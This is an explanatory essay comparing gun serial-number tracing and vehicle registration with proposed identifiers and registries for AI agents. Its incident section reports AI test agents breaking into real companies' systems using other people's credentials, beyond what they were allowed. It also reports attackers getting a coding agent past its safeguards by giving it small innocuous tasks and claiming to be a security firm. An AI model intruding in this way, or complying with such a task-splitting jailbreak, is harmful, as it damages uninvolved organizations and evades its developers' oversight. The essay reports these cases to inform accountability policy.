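# What gun tracing and vehicle registration teach about identifying deployed AI agents

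## How does a trace get from an act to a person?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending requests, buying goods or running code, with little human direction. Agents now act on other people's websites, shops and company networks, and the owners may see what an agent did but have no way to learn who was behind it. Several proposals would therefore give each agent an identifier, a unique mark or string that leads back to a responsible person or company. Guns have carried serial numbers and cars plates for generations, so there is a long record of what such marks achieve.

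*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) attaches the identifier to an instance, which is one running copy of an AI system with its own user and history of interaction. The simplest example is a single chat session. The paper chose the instance over the model because two instances of the same model can behave quite differently. Their users give them different instructions, and one may malfunction or be hijacked by an attacker. The deployer is the organization that runs the system for users, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, or a smaller firm that modifies a system from one of them and serves it to its own customers. The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts. A registry is a set of records, kept by a state or a company, that links identifiers to persons.

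Attribution means establishing two separate things, which agent did something and who is responsible for it. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes between attributing an attack on computers to a machine, to the person who pressed the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. With an agent, there may have been nobody at the keys, because a principal can give one broad instruction and the agent can arrive at the harmful action by itself hours later.

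### Four conditions, multiplied

A trace gets from an act to a person only if four things are true:

1. The thing that acted carries a mark.
2. The mark survives, and someone reads it correctly.
3. A record links the mark to a person.
4. That person did the act, or leads investigators to whoever did.

The UK Parliament's *Motor Car Act 1903* required county councils to register every car and assign it a separate number, and the car had to bear a mark showing the number and the council. It was an offence to drive with an obscured or illegible mark, to forge a mark, or to lend one fraudulently. If a reckless driver refused to give a name, or gave a false one, the car's owner had to provide any information that might help identify the driver. Parliament evidently expected that a number would often lead to someone other than the driver.

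A century later, in 2005, governments made similar commitments for military and civilian small arms in the United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace*. They agreed to have every weapon marked at manufacture, on a part whose destruction would permanently disable the weapon. The mark must be readable and durable, and, as far as technically possible, examiners must be able to restore it after someone has tried to remove it. States must keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records for at least 20. The instrument does much less to meet the last condition. It defines tracing as following a weapon to the point at which it became illicit, which may be several owners away from whoever fired it.

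A trace succeeds only if every condition is met, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of meeting each condition. The rates in this table are invented to show the arithmetic for 1,000 harmful acts.

| Condition | Invented rate, among acts that got this far | Acts still traceable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The thing carries a mark | 0.9 | 900 |
| The mark survives and someone reads it | 0.9 | 810 |
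| A record links the mark to a person | 0.8 | 648 |
| That person did it or leads to whoever did | 0.5 | 324 |

The product, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, is about 0.32, so about two in three acts cannot be traced to a person even though three of the four rates are at least 0.8. If nobody could remove or misread a mark, the result would rise only to 0.40, because traces would still fail at the record or at the link from the record to the person. Raising the last rate from 0.5 to 0.7 would do more, bringing the total to about 0.45. Better cryptography can make an AI agent's mark harder to forge, but it cannot ensure that the record has the right name or show that the named person gave the order.

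Multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if each rate is measured among the cases that passed the step before. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that dealers hold a sale record for 80 percent of all crime guns, meaning guns used or possibly used in a crime, but for 95 percent of those with a legible serial number. The second rate is higher because people who file off serial numbers also tend to get their guns outside the licensed trade. The right factor is then 0.95. Multiplying by 0.8 would count guns that lack both a legible serial number and a sale record twice.

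Published completion rates need the same care, since an agency may count a trace as complete before it reaches a buyer. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) is the US agency that traces guns. The completion rates in its *National Tracing Center* (2023) include any trace that confirmed the maker or importer, which can be several steps short of a buyer's name.

### Guns: backwards through the trade

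US gun tracing relies on the Gun Control Act of 1968. The Act required makers and importers to put a serial number on the frame or receiver (the central part) of every gun, and required licensed dealers to record every gun they receive or transfer. A trace follows a recovered gun from its maker through dealers to the last known retail purchaser.

A trace begins when police who have a gun in hand send its description to ATF's National Tracing Center. Police choose whether to request a trace unless state law requires one. Staff at the center first check the description, since about 30 percent of guns arrive misidentified, and they can correct most of the errors. They then look for a match in the center's own records, such as earlier traces, theft reports, and the reports that dealers must file when one buyer takes two or more handguns within five business days. If nothing matches, they ask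 the maker or importer where the gun with that serial number went. The maker or importer usually names a wholesaler, the wholesaler names a dealer, and the dealer looks up the form that the buyer filled in at the sale. The law gives each of these businesses 24 hours to reply. ATF's *National Tracing Center (NTC) Trace Request*, a 2025 filing, reports that a successful trace passes through 3.5 licensed businesses on average and that the average processing time is 9.3 days. In urgent cases the center aims to finish within 24 hours.

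Many gun dealers have gone out of business by the time someone requests a trace. Dealers who close must send their records to ATF's tracing center within 30 days, and staff there scan the paper into images. By ATF's count, staff used these records for 53 percent of all trace requests between 2000 and 2021. In 2021, dealers sent in 65 million pages, and the center had a backlog of 47 million.

Congress chose this roundabout method. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2022) lists four provisions of law that forbid a national registry of most modern firearms, though several states keep their own registries. Some large companies let the center query their electronic sales records directly. According to ATF's *Fact Sheet*, the data stay with the company and staff can search them only by serial number, so they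 can find a gun's buyer but can't look up a person and list that person's guns.

A trace normally ends at a retail sale. If the first buyer later trades the gun in to a dealer, a trace may reach the next buyer too, but a private resale, a gift or a theft leaves no entry in the dealers' books. Sometimes the buyer is the culprit. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in July 2022, agents traced the gun he had left behind to its original purchaser, Robert Crimo III, until then unknown to them, and police arrested him within hours. In other cases the buyer only gives investigators a lead. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, a trace led agents to a purchaser in a nearby town, and further intelligence they received on the way to that interview allowed them to identify the shooter. Both accounts come from ATF (2026),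 a leaflet written in defense of the tracing center, and they show what a trace can do but not how often it succeeds.

Police request most traces after finding a gun, investigating one or charging someone with a weapon offense, as crime data analyst Jeff Asher pointed out in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story* (2026). Nearly 10 percent follow a violent crime. So the act is often possession, and police want to learn how the gun got there.

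The owner of a website that an agent has abused may have to ask one company, which refers them to another that knows the customer, much as ATF traces a gun from maker to dealer. But ATF starts with a physical object, while the website owner has only logs of what the agent sent. If those requests carried no identifier, nobody can examine the agent afterwards to find one.

### Vehicles: one record, kept current

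Cars have a different kind of record from guns, and ATF's leaflet describes a case that used both. In January 2023 a gunman killed eleven people in Los Angeles County. California's own system returned nothing for a gun recovered at the scene, but ATF's trace identified a suspect. Investigators matched him to a vehicle registered in his name, and the next day police located the vehicle and the man.

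New York was the first US state to require registration, in 1901. In Britain the demand came from people whom motorists had hit. Hansard (1902), the record of parliamentary debates, records a request by Sir Howard Vincent, a member of Parliament, for a way to identify cars that broke the law or caused damage. The following March he asked for a conspicuous number so that injured pedestrians and carriage owners could find the car's owner, as they could elsewhere in Europe (Hansard, 1903). Days later another member cited an accident as a reason for marking all cars. The minister replied, also in Hansard, that police had caught that driver within hours. They had done so without a compulsory number, so the use of an identifier in solving a case doesn't show that the case depended on it.

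Local authorities kept the British registers at first, and a national body, now called the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), later took them over (*How tradition became letter of the law*, The Independent). US states run their own. Unlike a gun dealer's records, these registers track a car after its first sale. In Britain, the seller notifies DVLA of the new keeper (Woodhouse and Jain, 2025, *How to transfer car ownership and update car tax*). The registered keeper is the person recorded as responsible for the vehicle, who need not be its driver or its legal owner. The authorities contact the keeper first about a speeding ticket or a parking fine (Auto Express). If people report their sales, one lookup can therefore identify the current keeper, whereas tracing a gun can require a series of inquiries to dealers.

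A car also carries two marks. The plate is large enough for a witness or a camera to read on a moving car, and the owner can unscrew it. The vehicle identification number, or VIN, is small and permanent, and the manufacturer assigns it. American makers have used VINs since 1954. According to *Vehicle Identification Number Requirements* (2008), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a standard that took effect in 1969 required the number to be sunk or embossed into a part of each passenger car, and every road vehicle since the 1981 model year has needed a 17-character VIN in a fixed format. For a large manufacturer, the first three characters identify the maker and the next five describe the vehicle. The ninth is a check digit, calculated from the others to catch copying errors. The last eight give the model year, the plant and a sequence number.

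In the United States, anyone standing by a car's windshield can read the VIN through the glass, though it is inconspicuous and people sometimes call it hidden. Since the 1987 model year, manufacturers have also had to mark major parts in car lines with high theft rates, so that police can trace parts from stolen cars, under a program described in *Vehicle Identification Numbers (VINs)*. Swapping a car's license plates changes neither the VIN nor the markings on its parts.

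An agent could display an identifier much as a car displays its plate. The plate is visible throughout the journey, whereas a shooter who leaves with the gun takes the serial number along. An agent could present its identifier with every request, and the receiving system could log it at the moment of the act. But an agent has no equivalent of the VIN, because it has no chassis into which a maker could stamp a permanent second mark, and its user can close one instance and open another in seconds. Unlike a car or gun, an agent can also start further instances that act separately. Chan and colleagues suggested linking each new instance's identifier to that of the instance that created it. They also warned that anyone can imitate a plain text string giving a system's name, so the receiver needs some way to verify the identifier.

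### Four uses of an identifier

People want identifiers for several purposes, and a trace good enough for one may be useless for another.

One of the original aims of the VIN was to deter misuse. According to NHTSA, regulators wanted to reduce car theft partly because they assumed that people drive more dangerously in stolen cars. Any deterrent effect happens before there is anything to trace. It depends on what a potential offender believes about the chance of being caught and the penalty, so a poor tracing system that people fear might deter more misuse than a good one that nobody has heard of.

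Most people think of tracing as a way to investigate a case, which is also its most demanding use. All four conditions must hold for one particular act, and the answer must come soon enough to help. Even then, a name is only a lead, and investigators need other evidence to show what that person did.

Investigators looking for patterns across cases need less from each trace. In 2023 a gun dealer in the Atlanta area reported suspicious bulk purchases by young men paying cash. Investigators traced about 116 guns, found other dealers selling the same type of weapon, and connected them to more straw purchasers (people who buy guns on someone else's behalf). According to ATF, the trail led to a group smuggling guns into Mexico, and prosecutors charged nine people. A single trace that ended at one of those buyers would have revealed little. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a run of complaints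 from unrelated websites that all lead to one customer of one deployer. Nobody could spot that pattern if the identifier changed from site to site and no one held the key to link the records.

A product can be recalled, or an agent stopped, without identifying a culprit. A carmaker with a faulty brake part needs to know which cars have it and where their keepers live now. The VIN identifies the cars, and an up-to-date register gives the keepers' addresses. Dealers' gun records would work poorly for a recall, because the first buyer may have sold the gun years ago. Chan and colleagues gave a similar reason for AI identifiers, which is that people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Agents can be easier to stop than cars or guns, because a deployer that receives a valid identifier can halt the instance on its own servers without learning who the principal is.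 That advantage disappears when users run the system on their own hardware, because there is no outside deployer to contact.

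## Which identifiers have been proposed for AI agents?

Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that deployers issue the identifiers, because a deployer knows when a user opens a new session. Each ID would contain an identifier, which is a string that refers to a single instance, and attributes. The attributes are any facts about the instance that might help someone decide whether to deal with it or work out afterwards what went wrong. In the simplest version, the string joins a code for the system to a code for the instance. Every session on the same version of ChatGPT would then have the same system code and a different instance code.

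For a first trial, Chan and colleagues suggested that an ID include or link to a system card (a developer's published description of a system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. The list does not include the user's name. They thought an ID should perhaps point to the user only where the stakes are high, as when a company lets an AI system work with critical infrastructure. In other cases, anyone who wants the user's name must ask the deployer, and the trace depends on how well the deployer knows its customers.

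An agent instance sends its ID with its requests, so the services, people and other agents it deals with receive the ID immediately. Auditors and regulators may get it later, from one of those recipients or from stored records. The deployer can show different attributes to different recipients. For example, an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it runs under, might reveal that somebody has tried to switch off its safety rules. A bank would want to know that, but the same prompt might contain the user's private details.

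Software has no frame or receiver to carry a serial number, so deployers need rules for when an instance is new. Chan and colleagues proposed that a saved session keep its ID when the user reopens it, because its history still helps explain its behavior. If the user asks for a second answer to the same question and continues from both, each branch gets its own ID with a link to the original. Fine-tuning, or further training on a customer's data, changes a system's behavior, so the system needs a new system code. A user can avoid these links by copying an old conversation into a fresh session, and can also combine instances from two deployers into one system without either deployer noticing.

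In one of their imagined cases, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents, some of them through other deployers. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers, with a warrant if they need one, and follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could already try to trace the callers' IP addresses (the numbers that locate computers on the internet) through internet providers, so in this case IDs might only save them time.

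A scammer could also pick deployers that issue no IDs, or run the agents without a deployer. The telephone company would then have to refuse service to any agent without an ID. For people who run agents on their own hardware, Chan and colleagues suggested an automatic issuing service modeled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections, but they left the details to later work.

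They recommended only limited experiments, because IDs impose burdens, create privacy risks and could have wider effects that nobody has studied. They thought the best places to start were services that let an agent move large sums of money or contact people. Even there, a service should admit agents without IDs, though it might limit how many requests they can make.

### Adding a legal identity

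A year later, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addressed the missing name through a process called identity binding. Somebody verifies the identity of a person or company, then links it to an agent or to the agent's actions. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it on request, much as internet providers give customer details to criminal investigators. The paper left open who could make such a request and on what grounds. It also left open which actions to bind, since attaching a name to every mouse click would be impractical.

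Chan and colleagues compared identity binding to the way plates and registries connect cars to drivers. A plate identifies the registered keeper, who may not have been driving. That looser link may suit agents better, because an employee may give an agent its task, a manager may review its work, and their employer may also bear some responsibility. Chan and colleagues argued that binding is useful even when the named person is only partly responsible, because it gives courts and injured parties somewhere to begin.

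They also proposed certificates, in which a developer, user or outside auditor vouches for some property of an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without human approval. A company then called TRUSTe sold similar certificates for websites' privacy practices, often without doing any checks. A 2009 study that the paper cites found that sites with the certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Operators with something to hide had more reason to buy one. An agent's ID could carry an equally unreliable certificate, and even a perfectly secure identifier would prove only that the certificate belonged to that agent.

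An ID is useful only if the recipient can recognize it. A website's owner may also struggle to require IDs only from agents, because ordinary programs visit the same pages and have no IDs to show. Chan and colleagues therefore suggested giving agents a separate interface, with faster service or fewer restrictions to attract them. The site could require IDs there without affecting other visitors.

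### One purchase through a registry

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Dan Hendrycks and Leo Wu of the Center for AI Safety described a registry that would do the intermediary's job (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu 2026). It uses pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, which means that the agent shows each counterparty a different identifier and only the registry can link any of them to the principal. The design came out of an August 2026 workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, standards bodies and regulators.

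Suppose Maria tells her agent to buy two concert tickets for at most $200. Under Hadfield and colleagues' proposal, the agent first has to register with a third-party registry, which ties it to Maria. The registry also stores a profile of the agent. This includes a "bill of materials" that names the company providing the agent, the AI models it uses and the evaluations they have gone through. The profile also names Maria as the principal and records what the agent may do (buy two tickets for up to $200) and who approved it (Maria). It might also give the agent's purpose. Hadfield and colleagues don't specify how the registry would check that Maria is who she claims to be, although tracing the agent to her depends on that check.

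The agent then goes to a ticket seller and presents the identifier meant for that seller. The seller can ignore the identifier, ask the registry whether it exists, or, if the agent permits it, ask for particular parts of the profile. For a $180 sale, the seller might want to see only the spending limit. A bank asked to transfer a large sum might insist on the principal's name. When the agent pays, the payment company receives a different identifier, so the two companies can't match their records by comparing identifiers. The companies may still be able to match the records by other means, and a seller that posted paper tickets would need Maria's address anyway.

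Three weeks later, the seller's staff discover that the agent reserved 400 seats for an hour while it compared prices, which kept other customers from buying them. Their logs contain the identifier, so they take it to the registry. Hadfield and colleagues write that counterparties could trace an agent to a legal person by sending requests to the registry as necessary. They also suggest that a neutral third party could hold the sensitive data in escrow and disclose some or all of it only through due process of law, after an agent has caused harm. If that rule applied, the seller would need something like a court order to get Maria's name. The proposal doesn't cover what a seller in one country would have to show to a registry in another.

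Besides the name, the seller gets information that a license plate wouldn't provide. The agent's profile shows that Maria approved the purchase of two tickets, whereas no vehicle register records where the keeper told the driver to go. The profile also names the agent's provider, whose logs may show what the agent was doing. It can't show whether the agent decided on its own to reserve 400 seats or was hijacked by a web page it had read.

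Hadfield and colleagues compare their identifier to a license plate because it means little without the registry. But a plate looks the same to everyone, so two witnesses can compare what they saw. Two ticket sellers abused by the same agent would hold different identifiers for it, and only a registry that received complaints from both could link the incidents.

The scheme would be easy to start because it needs no new law or government body, and companies could use existing and proposed technical standards. Checks would be optional, so an unregistered agent could still buy from any seller that didn't ask for an ID. For riskier activities, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesizing biological materials, Hadfield and colleagues say that agents might have to provide more information than an ID. They also want identifiers to work for agents that split, copy themselves or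 merge, and for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They don't explain how a registry would record a merger or keep track of copies that exist for only a fraction of a second.

### Signed requests

In Maria's purchase, the seller also needs to know that the agent presenting an identifier is entitled to use it. Cryptographic signatures can help with that, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that is developing a standard way for automated programs to sign their requests to websites. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, and Sandor Major works at Google. The working group's draft from September 2026, Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describes these steps:

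1. The company that provides the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. When the agent sends a request, its software signs parts of the request with the private key and adds the web address.
3. The website's server fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the server can log the address and apply the site owner's rules for it, such as a limit on the number of requests.

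The recipient learns that someone holding a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless, or whether anybody authorized the request. It also doesn't identify a human user. They advise against assigning a key to an individual, because websites could use it to track that person, and prefer keys that represent a company or a role.

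In a dispute, it matters which parts of the request the signature covers. At a minimum, it covers the name of the website, the address of the public keys, the times the signature was made and will expire, and a fingerprint of the key. It need not cover the page the agent asked for or any data it sent. If the ticket seller has only this minimal signature with a request to reserve 400 seats, it can prove that the key holder signed something for this website, but someone who had observed a harmless request could have reused its signature for the reservation before the signature expired. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours.

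A signer can prevent this by making the signature cover the page and a digest of the data (a short code calculated from the content that changes if the content does). The draft leaves both optional. Most automated requests only fetch a page, and a compulsory digest would force agents to hold data in memory instead of sending it as they go. Leaving both optional is reasonable for counting visits from a search engine's crawler. A shop that may later need to prove what an agent ordered should ask for signatures that cover more. The draft allows a website to reject an unsigned request, ask for a signature and specify additional headers for it to cover.

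A signed request resembles a company's name on the side of a van. A pedestrian can see whom to call, but only the company's records show who was driving. The signature is much harder to fake than the lettering. However, the van also has a license plate issued by a public authority, and a signed request has no equivalent. Anyone who controls a web address can publish keys there. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon the address and start again at another, and Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this. They designed the protocol for honest operators that want websites to recognize them.

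A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), would let a signer give more information about itself by writing a file, called a signature agent card, that states its identity, its purpose, how many requests to expect from it, and its keys. Meunier and Major describe the registry as a list of the web addresses where signers publish their keys. A website that uses the list must still fetch the keys from those addresses.

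### An identifier tied to a chip

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a more ambitious draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a worldwide register of agents modeled on the system for internet domain names. A governing authority would set the rules and approve the other participants. Registry operators would keep the databases, as Verisign does for addresses ending in .com. Registrars would compete to serve customers, as GoDaddy does for domain names. A large organization could also run a register for its own agents.

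The strongest form of this identity relies on a security chip found in many computers. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, and according to the draft, nobody can extract or copy the key. To enroll, an agent proves to a registrar that it has access to such a chip. The registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate, and the registry operator checks that no other agent in its database has used the same chip. The agent then receives a permanent number, and the registrar issues it digital tokens to show to websites. Websites can verify the tokens with a widely used standard that lets people log in to one service with an account from another.

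Drake mainly aims to stop one operator from cheaply creating thousands of false identities, so each identity at the top level requires a separate chip. Identities tied to USB security keys, to secure areas inside other processors and to simulated chips on rented servers rank below that. Agents without any of this hardware can still enroll at the lowest level. Websites would see an agent's level and could set their own rules. A financial service might accept only agents with a physical chip or key, while a public chat service might accept all agents.

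This design comes closer than the others to giving an agent something like a VIN. But it identifies the computer, and an agent is a program that can run on many computers or share one with many other agents. An operator with a thousand instances on one server would have to put them all under one identity or enroll most of them at a weaker level.

The register also might not name a person, because Drake wrote it for "non-human entities" and made human operators optional. Drake compared it to a birth certificate office that leaves policing to others. A website could recognize an agent that had misbehaved before and refuse to deal with it. But if nobody had recorded an operator, an injured party would have the agent's permanent, hard-to-forge number and no one to sue. In the hypothetical calculation for the four conditions, this design would raise the first two rates and leave the third unchanged.

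### What is law, what is a draft and what is running

Signed requests are already in use, but the standard is unfinished. Meunier and Major note that existing deployments still send a header in an earlier version's format, and they allow websites to accept it. Their IETF draft expires on March 5, 2027, since such drafts last at most six months unless someone updates or replaces them. The working group intends it to become a standard, but even then companies could choose whether to sign their agents' requests, and websites could choose how to treat unsigned ones. Drake's proposal is less advanced. It is one person's draft and expires on October 16, 2026.

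The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a narrower but binding rule. Article 50(1) requires that people be able to know when they are interacting with an AI system. The notice need not identify the system or who is behind it, as Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024. A license plate, by comparison, identifies a particular car. Because the duty is owed to people, it may also do little for a website whose server deals with an agent automatically. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2025 that identifiers could become part of these notices.

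Estonia has gone furthest toward an official identifier. In June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan for "AI ID codes" that would let an agent act for a person, company or organization within set limits. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), a user could let an agent view data without changing it, prepare a document, or make payments up to a certain amount. People would no longer have to give an assistant access to everything they can do online. In *Built for Delegation* (2026), Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, explained that the plan extends the country's existing system for digital identity and delegated authority. He wrote that it grants agents no legal personhood, contrary to some newspaper reports that Estonia was about to give software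 legal rights.

The first version of the plan would have let both people and companies register agents, with several agents per person. By October, a revised draft would let only individuals register, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further. The code would link the agent to its user in a shared register, where authorities could check whom it was acting for. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, said that the codes would help people distinguish their own actions from those of software acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own.

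The sharpest criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the company sent the government 11 pages of objections, calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, said that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need a means of identification and signing about as strong as the ID cards and phone apps Estonians use. He has a point, since without a key, anyone who learns an agent's code can repeat it. He warned that if users gave weakly protected agents broad powers, the security of the whole system could fall. The State Chancellery was the only government body that had approved the draft by the deadline, and no ministry had.

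Estonia's cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on November 12. Teige (2026), in *Estonia’s Code for AI*, reports that it would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code. *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), from the Russian-language business outlet Деловые ведомости, says the code is meant to distinguish a person's actions from an agent's and keep the agent's actions safe, controllable and linked to a specific person. Supporters called the plan bold, while critics called it a PR stunt. The bill still needs parliament's approval, and registration would be voluntary. A fraudster would have no reason to register, so the code would mostly help honest users show what they had delegated.

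Unlike car registration laws, none of these designs would require every agent to be registered. The table compares them. Only the EU's rule is a legal requirement.

| Design and status | What it identifies | Who keeps the record | Who can look it up | Compulsory? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instance IDs, Chan and colleagues, 2024 (proposal) | One instance | The deployer | Whoever deals with the instance sees the ID; the deployer may reserve the user's name for authorities | No, though a service could require it |
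| Identity binding, Chan and colleagues, 2025 (proposal) | The person or company tied to an agent or its actions | Possibly a trusted intermediary | Authorized parties, on terms still to be settled | No, though platforms could require it |
| Pairwise identifiers, Hadfield and colleagues (proposal) | An agent and its principal | A third-party registry, with sensitive data possibly in escrow | Counterparties can check the identifier and permitted parts of the profile; escrowed data needs due process | No, though a counterparty could insist |
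| Signed requests, Meunier and Major (draft standard, already in use) | A web address and a key published there, usually by the agent's provider | The signer | Anyone can fetch the public keys; they contain no user's name | No |
| Hardware-based registry, Drake (individual draft) | An agent, tied to a chip where one is available | Registry operators | Any service that accepts the tokens can verify the agent's number and security level | No |
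| Agent code, Estonia (bill approved by the cabinet) | The user on whose behalf an agent acts | A shared register | Authorities | No |
| AI notice, EU AI Act, Article 50(1) (law) | Only the fact that a system is AI | No registry | People who interact with the system receive the notice | Yes |

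## How have AI agents been identified after real incidents?

AI agents have already broken into companies' systems and attacked a person's reputation. People had to work out where each agent came from without an identifier designed for that purpose. The clues they used suggest how much such an identifier would have added.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out the entire attack. Staff used another AI model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the intruder's actions within hours. But they couldn't tell who had sent the agent or which model it used. It might have been a commercial model whose safety rules somebody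 had bypassed, or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which didn't know this either. According to its later technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity on its internal systems. Staff connected this to a cybersecurity test the company was running on its own models, but had no reason yet to connect it to Hugging Face.

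OpenAI's staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, after finding Hugging Face credentials (secret strings that give access to an account or system) among files that the agents had stored in somebody's account at a third company. They contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same account and an OpenAI hostname (the name of a computer on a network). OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. That was five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

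The credentials worked like serial numbers on stolen goods. If police find a gun in a suspect's house and its serial number matches a theft report, the number identifies the victim, and the gun's location points to the thief. Hugging Face could recognize its own credentials in the same way. But an intruder can copy a credential without taking it from its owner, so two unconnected intruders might hold the same one. OpenAI concluded from the match only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The hostname and the shared account made the connection much more likely.

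The hostname pointed to OpenAI but would have been weak evidence by itself. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its computers could have appeared in the records for ordinary reasons, and an intruder can plant a name to mislead investigators. Neither company had enough evidence until they compared their findings.

Knowing the source also changed what people thought had happened. Hugging Face had reported a suspected crime, but after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, and liability remained unresolved.

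### What an identifier would have changed

A law requiring identifiers for deployed agents would not have covered these agents, because OpenAI was still testing them internally. The instance IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed probably wouldn't have covered them either, since the agents had no outside user and OpenAI didn't intend them to interact with Hugging Face. The agents were like a prototype car that leaves the test track without plates, but police can stop and examine a car, while Hugging Face had only its logs to examine.

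Even if OpenAI had given its test agents IDs, the name that Hugging Face saw could have belonged to someone who had nothing to do with the attack, because the agents acted through other people's accounts. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the models had got into four accounts on four services. Modal Labs, which runs customers' programs on its servers, said on July 28 that OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems. A day later Hugging Face clarified that the agent had used a program that one of Modal's customers had left open, and that nobody had compromised Modal's own infrastructure. A witness who reads the plate of a stolen car has a similar problem, but the car's keeper will probably notice that the car is gone, while an account's owner may not notice that someone else has used it.

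Signed requests would have had the same problem. If an agent sends a signed request to a program on another company's server, and that program then contacts Hugging Face, the second request doesn't carry the agent's signature. Investigators could still find the signature by asking the other company for its logs, but only if every company along the way had kept its records. Hugging Face couldn't have solved this by demanding an ID from every agent either, because a request an agent makes with somebody's credentials can look like it came from that person.

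Even a perfect identifier would not have prevented the intrusion, because Hugging Face detected the agents only around the time they finished. Forlini's timeline has them starting on July 9 and finishing on July 13. An immediate lookup could have avoided about a week of uncertainty. For OpenAI, the main benefit would have been an earlier warning to stop the agents. It was still running the test when its own alert came on July 19, so it might have stopped them sooner.

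### Misuse that a developer found in its own logs

Tracing is easier when the agent runs on a developer's servers under a customer's account. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days its investigators worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, and notified affected organizations and the authorities. The attackers went after about 30 targets and succeeded in a handful of cases. They got past Claude's training by giving it small, innocent-looking tasks, but Anthropic reports that the sustained attack eventually triggered detection.

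Like the instance ID that Chan and colleagues proposed, an account number lets the deployer find related activity and shut it down. But the targets couldn't see the account number. If each of the agent's requests had come with an ID, and the attackers hadn't removed it, one of the targets might have alerted Anthropic earlier.

The accounts didn't lead to anyone who could be taken to court. Anthropic judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the campaign, but it named no individuals and didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders can't check that judgment. The attackers had also told Claude that it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and doing defensive tests. If a registry profile like the one Hadfield and colleagues propose had stated the agent's purpose, any company that looked it up could have read the same lie.

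Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, not any work it may have done with other companies' models. Still, this kind of tracing has become routine. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include scams, surveillance and influence campaigns. Because these are all operations that Anthropic found, nobody can calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many the company missed.

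### Test agents that reached real companies

OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. The review began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day, staff had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27, and the two it reached hadn't noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings on July 30.

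Police request a gun trace after recovering a gun, but in this case the developer, Anthropic, started with its own records and searched for the victims. An identifier in the victims' logs would have made little difference at first because nobody was looking for one. Unlike most pedestrians hit by a car, an organization may not know that an agent has been in its systems. Once Anthropic had notified the victims, an identifier could have helped them separate the agent's actions from other activity in their logs.

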